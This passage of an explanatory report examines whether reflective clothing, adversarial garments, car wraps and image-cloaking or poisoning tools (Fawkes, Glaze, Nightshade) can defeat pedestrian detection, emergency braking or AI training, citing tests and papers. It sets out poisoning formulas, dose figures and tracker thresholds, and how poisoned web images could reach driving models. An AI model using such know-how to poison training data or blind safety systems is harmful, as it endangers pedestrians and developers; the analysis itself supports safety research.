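ADAC based the runs on the night-time tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, but set a separate reference speed for each car. Hesse points out that this rules out direct comparisons between cars. The Mercedes may not have faced the same difficulty as the Tesla, so its success is weak evidence that it has the better system. Comparisons between outfits on the same car are more useful and more relevant to this section.

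The child results are harder to interpret because the dummy in reflective clothing also carried a school bag, and the dark-clothed one didn't. A bag considerably changes the outline of a small body, so some of the failures could be due to the dummy's shape. The adult results don't have this problem, and they point to the reflective material or its position on the body.

ADAC strongly advises pedestrians to keep wearing reflective clothing, because its benefit to human drivers far outweighs the risk that AEB will fail. According to police figures in WinFuture's *ADAC schlägt Alarm* (2026), people become visible at night from about 25 metres away in dark clothes, 40 metres in light ones and up to 140 metres with reflective material. At 50 km/h a car covers 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and 140 metres in about 10 seconds. In the first case the driver may barely have time to start braking before reaching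 the pedestrian. AEB is a backup for the driver, so making it more reliable would not justify giving up eight seconds of warning.

### Possible causes

Nobody has established why the brakes fail. The IIHS said the cause was unclear, although Kidd thought the moving strips had probably confounded the sensors. Strips on the joints help human drivers because people readily recognise a walking body from just a few moving points of light. A detector that has not learned this pattern of movement gains nothing from the strips' motion. Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the hardware is inadequate or the software is too "brittle" to handle the varied appearance of pedestrians at night.

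Glare is one possible explanation, but it does not fit the results well on its own. A strip that reflects the headlights can be so much brighter than its surroundings that it saturates part of the camera image, or makes the camera shorten its exposure until the rest of the body appears black. However, all six cars braked for ADAC's ordinary vest, which was also reflective, and the highly reflective IIHS jacket improved the Mazda's performance on the unlit road.

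The strips may instead break up the outline of the body. On a dark road, a camera may record someone in black clothes with strips as little more than a set of short, unconnected bright bars. A detector that relies on the proportions of head, torso and legs could then give the "person" class a low score. This would explain why strips on the limbs impaired detection more than a jacket, which at least forms one torso-shaped patch. It doesn't explain why the Honda didn't respond to the jacket either.

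According to Auto24's account of the ADAC study, the problem is reflectors placed low down. That would fit the different results for the vest, which covers only an adult's torso, and workwear with strips around the legs. A child's reflectors are also closer to the ground than an adult's. Roads have many other low reflectors, such as those on marker posts, crash barriers and parked cars, and a car that braked for all of them would be dangerous to follow. Engineers may have tuned the software to ignore them and made it ignore some pedestrians as well. This is a guess, but it would make the failure a side effect of preventing false alarms, like the missed detections that come with a higher detection threshold.

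ADAC suspects that the camera or radar registers something in the road, but the software that classifies road users doesn't label it a pedestrian. It expects that in many cases manufacturers could fix the problem with a software update, including on cars already sold. If an update fixed it without new hardware, that would be the best evidence so far that the software is at fault.

The software could have this weakness because its developers had too few examples of reflective clothing. A model trained mostly on people in everyday clothes has little basis for recognising a roadworker at night, and a team that tests only with dark-clothed dummies would not discover the weakness. Carmakers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check this explanation. All six cars in the ADAC study coped with an ordinary vest, which official tests also leave out, and this is slight evidence against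 it.

Two fairly simple experiments could separate some of these explanations. Testers could replace the reflective strips with matt white ones of the same size in the same places. If the car still failed to brake, the layout of the strips would be the more likely cause, and if it braked, the reflected light would be. Testers could also move the reflective strips from the legs to the chest to test the idea about low reflectors.

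### What the test dummy wears

Official and consumer tests dress the adult pedestrian dummy in similar colours. The US standard, FMVSS 127, specifies a black top and blue trousers, the same colours as in the IIHS ratings. Euro NCAP's adult dummy also has a dark top and blue trousers. UN Regulation 152, which the European Union applies to new cars, refers to the international standard ISO 19206-2 for its pedestrian dummy, which has similar colours.

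The tests differ more in their lighting. UN Regulation 152 checks pedestrian braking in daylight, when retroreflective strips have little effect. FMVSS 127 also covers darkness, with both low and high beams, and requires the car to avoid the mannequin altogether. The US road safety regulator issued it in 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. A car could meet that standard and still hit a roadworker in reflective clothing, because none of the required tests include such clothing.

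Euro NCAP also tests at night. In an article on the ADAC study, WinFuture reported that, as of the end of October 2026, the programme had not yet included different types of clothing and no law required such tests. The IIHS had published its warning almost two years earlier.

Regulators dress the test dummy in standard clothing because they need the same result at every test track, and because each extra outfit multiplies the number of runs. The IIHS needed 13 combinations of clothing and light to test one speed and one crossing direction. But manufacturers also know exactly what their cars will face when the outfit is fixed. Greg Brannon, AAA's director of automotive research, told Streetsblog USA that carmakers "are getting better at passing the standards" but that performance drops in conditions the standards don't cover. AAA wants the US government's consumer rating programme to add more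 night-time tests, including some with high-visibility clothing.

Some evidence suggests manufacturers would respond if that happens. The IIHS says carmakers were already working on night-time performance after its ratings began to emphasise it, and AAA's figure rose from zero to 60% in six years. Two production cars, the Subaru and the Mercedes, can already brake for at least some of the clothing that defeats their competitors.

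### From reflective strips to adversarial patterns

These results weaken the argument that adversarial clothing is harmless because finished cars, unlike research models, are too well engineered to be affected by a change of clothes. Adding strips to a sweatshirt made the Mazda go from losing most of its speed to not slowing at all. Clothing can have this effect whatever the wearer intends, even when it is lawful and, for many workers, part of the job.

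But the results don't show how often a car would miss someone in an adversarial shirt. Reflective strips affect the camera by reflecting the car's own headlights, mostly after dark. A printed pattern works only if the camera can resolve it, which is harder at night. A car that fails with one might work well with the other, so multiplying the Mazda's failure rate by the number of adversarial shirts sold would be meaningless.

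The consequences of a failure also differ. When AEB misses a roadworker in reflective clothing, the driver has probably noticed the worker from much farther away than usual. An adversarial print doesn't help the driver in this way at night, though its loud colours might by day. Testers would therefore need to try patterned clothing in daylight as well as in the dark, because the camera can resolve the pattern best in daylight.

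## Would a car fail to see someone in anti-surveillance clothing?

A car that relies on cameras alone could plausibly miss a pedestrian in anti-surveillance clothing, but a robotaxi that also has lidar and radar probably would not. These are inferences from research models, simulations and tests of other objects. No one appears to have published a test of a commercial anti-surveillance garment against a production vehicle.

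Several things have to go wrong before such clothing gets its wearer hit. The pattern has to fool the car's detection model as well as the one it was designed against. It then has to hide the wearer in enough camera frames for the car to lose track of them or never detect them. The car's other sensors have to miss the wearer too, and all of this has to last until the car is too close to stop. If the car has a driver, the driver also has to miss the wearer.

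### From missed frames to a missed person

The frames that matter are those recorded between the point where the detector would normally find a pedestrian and the last point at which the car can stop. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) puts the braking distance at about 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. If the detector first finds someone inside that distance, braking can soften the collision but not prevent it. Suppose a detector normally finds a pedestrian at 35 metres. At 30 mph, the car has 20 metres to travel before it must brake, which takes 1.5 seconds. A camera taking 20 pictures a second records 30 frames in that time, and the pattern has to work in most of them.

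This makes many clothing tests a poor guide to what a car would do. The T-shirt by Xu and colleagues worked well only within 4 metres, and the simulations of AdvTiles went no further than 9 metres. At 30 mph, a pattern that starts to work at 9 metres makes no difference, because the car has already seen the wearer and begun to brake. It could matter in a car park, where a car doing 10 mph needs only about 2 metres of hard braking to stop. The heated T-shirt, which worked at up to about 30 metres, is more worrying on an ordinary street.

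Cars also don't usually act on single frames. Software called a tracker links detections from one frame to the next, so it can ignore a brief false alarm and keep tracking a person through a short gap. Wang, Luo and colleagues took their tracker settings from existing driving software and research. The settings from Baidu's Apollo start a track after four detections in a row and drop it after six misses in a row, which take 0.3 seconds at 20 frames a second. Those from Autoware, an open-source system, use three and five. A tracker from a research paper drops a track only after 40 misses, or 2 seconds.

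Suppose a pattern makes the detector miss its wearer in 90% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the wearer in ten consecutive frames would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. But the print is fixed, and the light, angle and folds barely change in half a second, so a pattern that works in one frame will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, it works in every frame of nine approaches out of ten and fails in every frame of the tenth. The detector still misses the wearer in 90% of frames overall, but the chance of missing ten in a row rises from 35% to 90%.

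Whether this correlation hurts the wearer depends on how many detections the tracker needs. If one detection is enough to make the car react, independent misses are much safer, because the car would react in 65% of approaches, compared with 10% in the extreme correlated case. If the tracker needs four detections in a row, independent misses are worse. Any given run of four frames would then start a track only once in 10,000 times, so the car would hardly ever track the wearer, while in the extreme correlated case it would still do so in 10% of approaches.

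Real clothing falls somewhere between these extremes. When Zhou and colleagues tuned their pattern over whole walking sequences, it escaped detection in 86.2% of frames and throughout 39.6% of clips. When they tuned it frame by frame instead, those shares fell to 71.3% and 4.2%. The share of frames is the figure usually reported, but the share of clips matters more for tracking, and it fell much further.

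Designers have begun trying to make detection software miss the wearer for many frames in a row. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe clothing optimised this way because surveillance software passes its detections on to a tracker. They designed it for cameras mounted high beside roads, where the steep view distorts the pattern and hides part of it.

A pattern tuned for such a steep view may work less well on a car, whose camera sees people from almost level. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the earlier design AdvCaT hid its wearer in 58.2% of frames when the camera looked down at 70°, but in only 21.0% at 40°. Its designers had reported good results near eye level, so this drop doesn't mean it would fail completely at 0°. Still, a success rate from one camera height is weak evidence of how well a pattern works at another.

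### What cameras, radar and lidar measure

A camera records how much light of each colour arrives from each direction. Software can use this detail to read road signs, but the same detail allows a printed pattern to mislead it. A single camera doesn't measure distance directly, so the software estimates it from cues such as how large a person appears and where their feet meet the road.

Lidar fires laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away returns after about 133 billionths of a second, whatever the pedestrian is wearing. Ink may make the echo a little stronger or weaker, but the lidar still records a cluster of points in the shape of a body. *Zeus* (2020) describes how lidar added to the camera data on a self-driving car that won a collegiate competition twice. The car attached lidar points to each pedestrian it tracked, which gave it the person's position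 and direction of travel on a map seen from above. In one test it first detected a pedestrian more than 40 metres away.

Radar sends out radio waves and uses their reflections to measure how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching or receding. Cotton and printing ink hardly affect these waves. But radar gives a coarse picture, and a human body reflects much less than a car. Someone crossing the road is also moving mostly sideways relative to the car's direction of travel, so their echo can resemble that of a stationary object such as a signpost.

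Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the readings. If the car brakes when any one sensor detects an obstacle, the clothing has to fool all of them. If it brakes for a weak radar echo only when the camera confirms a pedestrian, fooling the camera is enough. Requiring confirmation helps prevent cars from braking for signposts, and it would fit ADAC's suspicion that cars detect people in reflective clothing but don't classify them as pedestrians.

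Robotaxis and privately owned cars differ widely in the sensors they use. The Argument's *No, Waymos aren't racist* reports that Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and imaging radar, while Tesla's cars use only cameras. A pattern that fooled a Waymo's cameras would still leave a moving, person-sized shape in the lidar data. A Tesla would have to rely on other cues in the same images, such as the wearer's movement, legs and shadow, or on a second camera with a different view.

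Waymo's cars have had 92% fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians than human drivers over the same distance, according to company statistics cited by The Argument. The article estimates the total distance at 240 to 250 million miles. The cars must have encountered people in all kinds of ordinary clothes, but probably very few in patterns designed to defeat a detector, so their safety record doesn't directly test whether a car would fail to see someone wearing one.

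A pair of cameras, like the Subaru's in the IIHS tests, can also measure distance by matching each point in one image with the same point in the other. A loud print might help because it gives the software more detail to match than plain black cloth does, but a repeating pattern could produce false matches. Nobody seems to have tested this with adversarial clothing.

### Clothing that defeats more than one sensor

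Adding sensors protects pedestrians less if one garment can fool several at once. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, made a shirt and trousers to fool detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. They divided the cloth into 25-millimetre squares and either printed each one or covered it with aluminium film. The print misleads the ordinary camera, while the film hides patches of body heat from the thermal camera and so breaks up the body's warm outline.

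Five volunteers wore the outfit or control clothing indoors and outdoors, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from all sides. The researchers sampled 5,220 pairs of visible and thermal images and counted a person as missed when no well-placed box scored at least 0.6:

| Detector | Adversarial outfit | Ordinary clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Merges the two images before detection | 73.5% | 15.2% |
| Merges features inside the network | 76.5% | 19.6% |
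| Merges two sets of detections | 79.2% | 15.3% |
| YOLOv11, visible images only | 61.2% | 9.4% |
| YOLOv11, thermal images only | 64.4% | 11.6% |

The detectors that combined both cameras missed the wearer more often than either single-camera detector, so combining sensors did not protect against a pattern designed for both. This doesn't prove that combining sensors makes detection worse, because YOLOv11 is also a newer and different model.

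It might be simpler and more effective for a car to run the two YOLOv11 detectors separately and react if either detects someone. The wearer would then have to escape both in the same frame. Based on the rates in the table, the chance of that is between 26% and 61%, depending on how much the detectors' failures overlap.

Zhu and colleagues presented this work in 2026 at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. They also tuned one pattern on several detectors at once, and in simulation it hid people from four other detectors between 76.4% and 99.0% of the time. The success rate was still at least 70% against each of eight defences. They didn't test the clothing on radar, lidar or a car. Aluminium reflects radar well, so the film might make the wearer easier to detect by radar.

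Event cameras are another proposed improvement. Each pixel records only changes in brightness, within millionths of a second. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors*, point out that a car at 60 km/h moves about half a metre in the 30 milliseconds between two frames of a conventional camera. To attack a detector trained on driving data, they printed a pattern of black and white blocks on paper, assembled it into clothing and filmed people moving in it.

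At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detector missed the wearer of the adversarial clothing throughout 74.3% of short sequences indoors and 46.0% outdoors. For two ordinary outfits, tested indoors, the figures were 4.3% and 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 cut the rates for the adversarial clothing to 2.1% indoors and 1.4% outdoors. But a separate measure of accuracy, which also penalises false and badly placed boxes, stayed at 0.0% indoors at every threshold. A braking system could therefore hardly have relied on the detections, even though the lower threshold produced some in nearly every sequence.

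The same study suggests that a T-shirt alone would do little against an event camera. In simulation, a pattern covering only the upper body kept the person hidden from start to finish in 4.7% of sequences, no better than a random pattern over the whole body. The figure was 21.9% for a pattern on the legs and 63.1% for one on the legs, arms and upper body. Walking legs change the image more than a torso does, which may explain the difference.

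Printed patterns have also affected a simulated driving system that uses lidar. *Dynamic Deception* describes a 2023 attack by Tong Wang and colleagues on Transfuser, a driving program that plans the car's path with a neural network trained on both camera images and lidar. They put a pattern on a pedestrian's clothes to make the car speed up and hit the pedestrian. Because the network uses both inputs, misleading camera data can affect the path even when the lidar has recorded the pedestrian's body. However, the pedestrian stood still in the middle of the road facing the car, which is close to ideal for a printed pattern.

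### Simulated streets and complete driving systems

A detector's high miss rate often has no effect on how the car drives. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested existing sticker attacks that hide stop signs, using a simulated car with a camera, a tracker, and planning and control software. One sticker hid the sign from its target detector in more than 70% of frames on average, but the car never ran a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The stickers worked well when the sign was far away but poorly in the last stretch before the car had to brake, and that stretch was long enough for the tracker to find the sign.

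The researchers then redesigned the stickers to work at the distances that decide whether a car can stop, which raised the rate of violations by about 70 percentage points on average. They did the same with the adversarial T-shirt by Xu and colleagues and counted how often the simulated car hit the pedestrian. In each cell of the table, the original shirt comes first and the redesigned one second, with ten runs for each:

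| Speed | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20% / 50% | 0% / 50% | 0% / 70% |
| 30 mph | 100% / 100% | 50% / 100% | 10% / 80% |
| 35 mph | 100% / 100% | 80% / 100% | 60% / 90% |

On average, the car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original shirt and 82% with the redesigned one. Speed made a large difference because a faster car has to spot the pedestrian from farther away. The detector usually found the pedestrian eventually, but too late. With the original shirt, YOLOv2 missed the pedestrian in no frames at 5 to 10 metres, but in 86.1% of frames at 15 to 20 metres and 96.1% at 20 to 25.

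The 47% is the more relevant average for privacy clothing, since someone who wants to avoid street cameras has no reason to tune a shirt for braking distances. It is not an estimate for today's cars, though, because the simulated car had no radar or lidar and its detectors are several generations old. The researchers added the patterns to real video digitally instead of filming printed shirts, and the collision figures compare the two shirts with each other, not with plain clothes. Some of the misses at 25 metres and beyond may be due to how small a person looks at that distance. The simulator also removed detections at random, although real misses come in runs.

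Clothing colours can cause trouble without being optimised to fool a car. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how industry tests automated driving systems, mentions that a car may partly or entirely miss pedestrians whose clothes blend into the background. Other failures only delay braking, as happened in *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) when a simulated car approached a stop sign with an adversarial pattern on it. At 30 mph, a car that brakes half a second late travels nearly 7 metres further, almost half the distance it needs to stop.

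The two-pedestrian experiment in *Dynamic Deception* tested whether clothing could make a car detect a stop sign that wasn't there. The researchers hid a pattern designed to be detected as a stop sign in a picture of a red camellia, and printed half of the picture on each of two T-shirts. In the CARLA driving simulator, the car came to a full stop in five of ten runs when the two people walked along the pavement in step with the car, and in none when they stood still.

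An unwanted stop is almost the opposite of failing to see someone and driving on. The pedestrians never stepped into the road, so the experiment couldn't show whether the car would have hit them.

The adversarial pattern may not have contributed much either. The same flower without the pattern produced three stops in ten runs, and ordinary shirts produced one. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the difference between five stops with the pattern and three without it. The driving program uses only camera images, and it was the only one of 27 that responded to stop signs as the researchers expected.

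The driving program reported pedestrians less often when the two walkers wore printed shirts. It reported pedestrians an average of 4.6 times per run when they wore ordinary shirts, 1.6 times with the adversarial pattern and 0.9 times with the plain flower. The numbers varied a lot from run to run, but they suggest that a print that makes software detect one thing can also make it miss the person wearing it, even if nobody designed the print to do that.

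### Stickers and T-shirts in front of real cars

The best evidence on how well research attacks work on production cars comes from road signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a team led by the University of California, Irvine tested stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Each car drove past the signs at 5 mph in bright sunlight, three times for each combination of sign, sticker design and research model.

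Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect, and the other two hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the designers of the three types of sticker had tested transfer between models. The type that transferred best in its designers' tests, at 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two that worked had managed only 18.9%. A garment's transfer rate between research models may be just as poor a guide to which cars it would fool.

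Memory may explain many of the failures. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and dropped it only when they had passed it. A sticker therefore has to work throughout the approach to hide a sign from such a car, but only once to make the car detect a sign that isn't there. Ningfei Wang, who led the study, said this makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected" (UC Irvine, 2025).

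This kind of memory helps pedestrians less. A stop sign doesn't move, so a car can safely store its position for a minute. A person may have walked 80 metres in that time, so a tracker has to discard a person's position much sooner. The low success rate for signs is mildly reassuring about transfer, but this difference means we can't assume the same rate for clothing.

The closest thing to a test of clothing on a real automated vehicle is the stop-sign T-shirt. Jason Carr, an Arizona man, wore it in front of Waymo's cars, at first stepping out from behind parked vehicles. Some viewers objected that the cars were stopping for a pedestrian who seemed about to cross, so Carr repeated the test from the pavement, and Carscoops reports that a car stopped again. The results were less consistent at night, possibly because the shirt didn't reflect headlights as a real sign does.

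Lidar and radar didn't prevent this, and there is no reason to expect them to. They can confirm that something solid is there, but a stop sign is recognisable mainly by its colour and lettering, which only the cameras record well. Carr thinks the cars may have taken the shirt for a sign held by a construction worker, in which case stopping was sensible. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, classes the event as a hazard and reports no actual harm.

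### What a wrapped car would mean for other drivers

Vehicle wraps raise the same question, because automatic emergency braking also has to recognise vehicles ahead. The pattern on Swearingen's Toyota is meant to stop software from recognising it as a car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* contrasts this with a clear sticker by the journalist Benn Jordan, which scrambles only the characters on a number plate. A driver who wanted to avoid plate readers could use something like the sticker with little risk of confusing another car's braking system, because the rest of the car would look normal. The wrap targets recognition of the car itself, which a braking system may also need.

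A following car with radar would still have a good chance of detecting the wrapped one. Cars are large and made of metal, so they reflect radar far better than people do, even when wrapped in vinyl. The main risk comes from cars that use only cameras, or that discard a stationary radar echo unless the camera recognises a vehicle. A camera may still detect the wheels, lights and shadow, and a human driver would find the wrap hard to overlook by day.

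Research on vehicle detectors gives no single figure for the risk. *PADetBench* (2024), which compared physical attacks on detectors, found that the attacks varied widely in their effect on vehicle detection and were much less effective against pedestrian detection. In *Safety2Drive* (2025), a set of simulated driving scenarios, adversarial patches clearly impaired detection when an oncoming vehicle passed but had little effect during a right turn. Camouflage over the vehicle showed the opposite pattern. A wrap that seems harmless in one manoeuvre could therefore be dangerous in another.

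The demonstration with the wrapped Toyota didn't test whether another car would brake for it. As with clothing, there appears to be no published test of a commercial wrap against a production vehicle's emergency braking. None of the studies or news reports on these products mentions an injury. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an injury would be linked to a pattern only if an investigator recorded what the victim was wearing, or how the car ahead looked, and thought to test whether the pattern had fooled the software.

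## Can image cloaks and artists' poisoning tools damage safety systems?

Unlike a patterned shirt, a cloaked photo or a poisoned painting could affect a car only by being in the data used to train its software. Experiments have shown that such pictures can corrupt face recognisers and image generators. No published evidence shows that they have damaged a safety system, and the way these tools work makes it unlikely that they would do so by accident.

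### How Fawkes teaches a recogniser the wrong face

Fawkes is a program that makes small changes to people's photos before they post them online. It is meant to protect people from companies such as Clearview AI, which has collected billions of photos from the web to identify strangers. A face recogniser converts each photo into a list of numbers called features, and photos of the same person normally have similar features. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) describes how to alter a person's photos so that their features no longer resemble those of the person's unaltered photos.

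The program first compares the user, say Alice, with a random selection of other people and picks someone whose features are very different. For each of Alice's photos x, it then takes a photo t of that person and looks for the change δ that solves

minimise Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(t)) subject to |δ| < ρ

Φ is the part of a recognition model that computes features, Dist is the distance between two sets of features, and ρ limits how much the picture may visibly change. In the published example, cloaked photos of the actor Gwyneth Paltrow still look like her to a human but have features close to those of Patrick Dempsey. Alice posts only cloaked photos. A company that trains its recogniser on them links Alice's name to the wrong features, so when a street camera films her real face, the recogniser identifies her as somebody else.

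Suppose a face recogniser used only two features instead of hundreds. Alice's real face is at (1, 1), the cloaked photos filed under her name are at (8, 8), and Bob's photos are at (3, 1). A new picture of Alice at (1, 1) is 2 units from Bob's photos and almost 10 from the cloaked ones, so the recogniser labels it "Bob".

In 2020, Shan and colleagues tried this on three commercial services. They uploaded 50 photos of one member of the team, then asked each service to recognise the same person in 32 uncloaked photos. The services failed at these rates:

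| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Cloak made with hardened models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hardened models had gone through adversarial training, which made the cloaks transfer much better. But these results come from a single face, under the assumption that the services had no uncloaked photos of it. Shan and colleagues warned that a company with many uncloaked photos of a person, for instance from friends or an employer's website, could defeat the protection.

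LowKey, a web application released in 2021, uses the same principle. It computes each cloak to fool several recognition models at once, which is meant to help the cloak fool models that LowKey's designers have never seen.

### How Nightshade corrupts an image generator

Glaze, from the same University of Chicago group as Fawkes, cloaks artistic style instead of faces. It shifts a picture's features towards a different style, so that someone who adapts a copy of an image generator to 10 or 20 pictures by one artist gets poor imitations. Nightshade, also from this group, aims to corrupt the base model that everybody uses, and has to do this with a small number of pictures among millions of ordinary ones.

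Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, give the example of making a generator draw cats when a user asks for dogs. The program collects photos of dogs with captions that are clearly about dogs. It asks an open-source generator for "a photo of a cat" many times and keeps the results as anchors. It then pairs each dog photo x with an anchor a and solves

minimise D(F(x + δ), F(a)) subject to ‖δ‖ < p

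F computes features as an image generator does, D is a distance, and p is the limit on visible change. The formula is almost the same as Fawkes's, with a generator in place of a face recogniser. A person who checks the result sees a dog with an accurate caption, but a generator trained on it receives the word "dog" with features that resemble a cat's.

This can work because even a huge training set holds relatively few pictures of any one thing. LAION-Aesthetic has 600 million captioned pictures, but more than 92% of concepts each appear in fewer than 240,000 captions. The poisoned pictures also all push the model toward the same change, whereas ordinary pictures of dogs vary a lot and push it toward different ones.

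Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on four generators. After training on 50 poisoned pictures for a concept, the generators failed to show that concept in 70% to 80% of the images they made for it, according to an automatic classifier. With 200 poisoned pictures, the failure rate was above 84%. Fifty were probably enough to make Stable Diffusion XL, then a new model, draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car. The damage spread to closely related words, such as from "dog" to "puppy" and "husky", but hardly affected unrelated ones.

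These numbers sound alarmingly small partly because three of the four generators were existing models that the researchers updated with 100,000 new pictures. About 0.1% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic mention dogs, so an update of that size might include around 100 ordinary pictures of dogs, and 100 poisoned ones would match that number. The researchers trained the fourth generator from scratch on a million pictures. A successful attack on it needed poisoned pictures equal to about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept, and the number needed rose in proportion as they added clean ones.

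### How long the protection has lasted

Face cloaks soon became outdated. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes and LowKey on photos of 530 celebrities. Against an older recogniser, the cloaks raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. But the original Fawkes, released in July 2020, had a substantial effect only on the recogniser it was tuned against. An April 2021 update fooled several more, but not MagFace, which had been released the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces.

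People can replace a patterned shirt that stops working, but they can't recall cloaked photos that a company has already copied, and the company can run a better recogniser on them years later. Switching to a stronger cloak doesn't help much either. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested a recogniser that failed every time when all of a person's photos were cloaked with the new version of Fawkes. When half the photos were cloaked with the old version instead, it made errors in only 6% of cases.

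A company that knows about the tools can defeat them without waiting. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cloaked public photos with Fawkes and LowKey, then trained a recogniser on both the cloaked and uncloaked versions. The cloaks had no effect on this recogniser. They also trained a detector that found 99.8% of cloaked photos.

A single uncloaked photo could greatly weaken the protection. In the two-feature example, suppose a friend posts one ordinary photo of Alice, at (1.2, 1.1). The new street-camera picture is only 0.2 units away, so the recogniser now identifies her as Alice. Shan and colleagues had reported more than 80% protection even when half of the training photos were uncloaked, but that relied on an additional decoy identity. For most adults, who already have ordinary photos online, the more pessimistic result is probably more realistic.

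Artists' tools have had similar problems. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) adapted an image generator to 18 protected pictures by each of ten artists. Crowd workers then compared the imitations with ones made from unprotected pictures. A 50% preference for each kind would mean the protection had achieved nothing. The best method for defeating the protection was to add random noise to the protected pictures and redraw them with an AI upscaler. With this method, workers preferred the imitations made from protected pictures more than 40% of the time for the median artist, for Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth.

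Crowd workers preferred 30% of the imitations made from Glaze-protected pictures, even though Hönig and colleagues had not tried to remove the protection. Glaze's own evaluation had implied a rate of at most 10%, and Hönig and colleagues had simply used a different training script. Most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part, so the judges were mainly laypeople, who may miss differences in style that an artist would notice.

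The Glaze team accepted part of this criticism and released version 2.1 with changes to resist the attack. It also argued that redrawing a picture destroys some of the texture a forger wants to copy, and that people use virus scanners and spam filters even though attackers sometimes get past them. These are reasonable arguments for using Glaze to make forgery harder, but the update doesn't protect pictures that forgers downloaded before its release.

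In 2025 researchers went further and automated the removal. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used the public tools to make large numbers of protected pictures and trained a model on them. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, LightShed estimates the change that a protection tool has added, written δ̂, and subtracts it:

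x_clean = x − δ̂

This works because the tools leave fairly regular patterns, which are easier to learn than the pictures themselves. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones, and also worked on Glaze.

Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that LightShed failed to remove Mist. They also tried ordinary image-to-image models against the protection tools and found that removing the protection did not require a specialised tool. Participants consistently preferred protected pictures cleaned with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to those cleaned with LightShed or the noise-and-upscale method.

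Designers are still producing new protections. *StyleProtect* (2025) focuses on the parts of a generator that respond most to style. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) tries to predict how well protection will work for a given artwork and tailor it to that work. This would address Hönig and colleagues' complaint that artists can't check how vulnerable they are. In early November 2026, Glaze's front page offered version 2.2, whose advertised improvement was support for newer graphics cards, and had no reply to LightShed.

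Developers can detect or clean most poisoned pictures, but only if they check for them. This is bad for artists and mostly good for safety systems.

### The route from a public picture to a car

A poisoned picture could affect a car only if a developer collected it from the web and trained a general vision model on it, and a car company then built its driving software on that model. Any resulting error would also have to survive all the later training and testing. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this sequence on other kinds of model, but apparently never all of it.

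Waymo has the best-documented link between a driving system and web-trained AI. In 2024, it presented EMMA, a research model built on Google's Gemini that plans a car's path directly from sensor data. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with two main parts, one of which is a vision-language model that handles pictures and text together. Waymo trained this model using Gemini, then adapted it to its own driving data, so that Gemini's general knowledge would help it understand rare situations. Gemini's training material includes web pages and images, so cloaked or poisoned images could, at least in principle, influence the driving system through Gemini.

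The other part, the sensor fusion encoder, combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects for quick reactions. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI, in *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that "milliseconds really matter" when something appears from behind a parked car. In August 2026, Waymo still described this division between fast sensor fusion and slower reasoning by the vision-language model. If a poisoned picture affected the car, it would be more likely to make the car misinterpret an unusual scene than overlook a pedestrian stepping off the kerb.

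There is less public evidence about other companies. Understanding AI reports that Tesla and Wayve, a British developer, describe their systems in similar terms to Waymo, but these descriptions of design don't show how much either system learned from web pictures and how much from footage recorded by cars. Makers of ordinary AEB rarely disclose their training data. Artists' pictures couldn't affect a detector trained only on labelled footage from a company's own cars, but they could affect one that started from a network pretrained on web images. They could also affect robots built on a general vision-language model, whose developers may have less footage of their own to correct it.

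Even where this route exists, Fawkes and Glaze are unlikely to cause harm. A cloaked photo of Alice may have someone else's facial features, but it still shows a person, so anyone labeling it for a pedestrian detector will mark it as one. Similarly, a painting of people in a street still shows people after it has been glazed. Of the tools described here, only Nightshade is designed to make a model confuse one kind of thing with another.

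### Deliberate attacks on web-scale data

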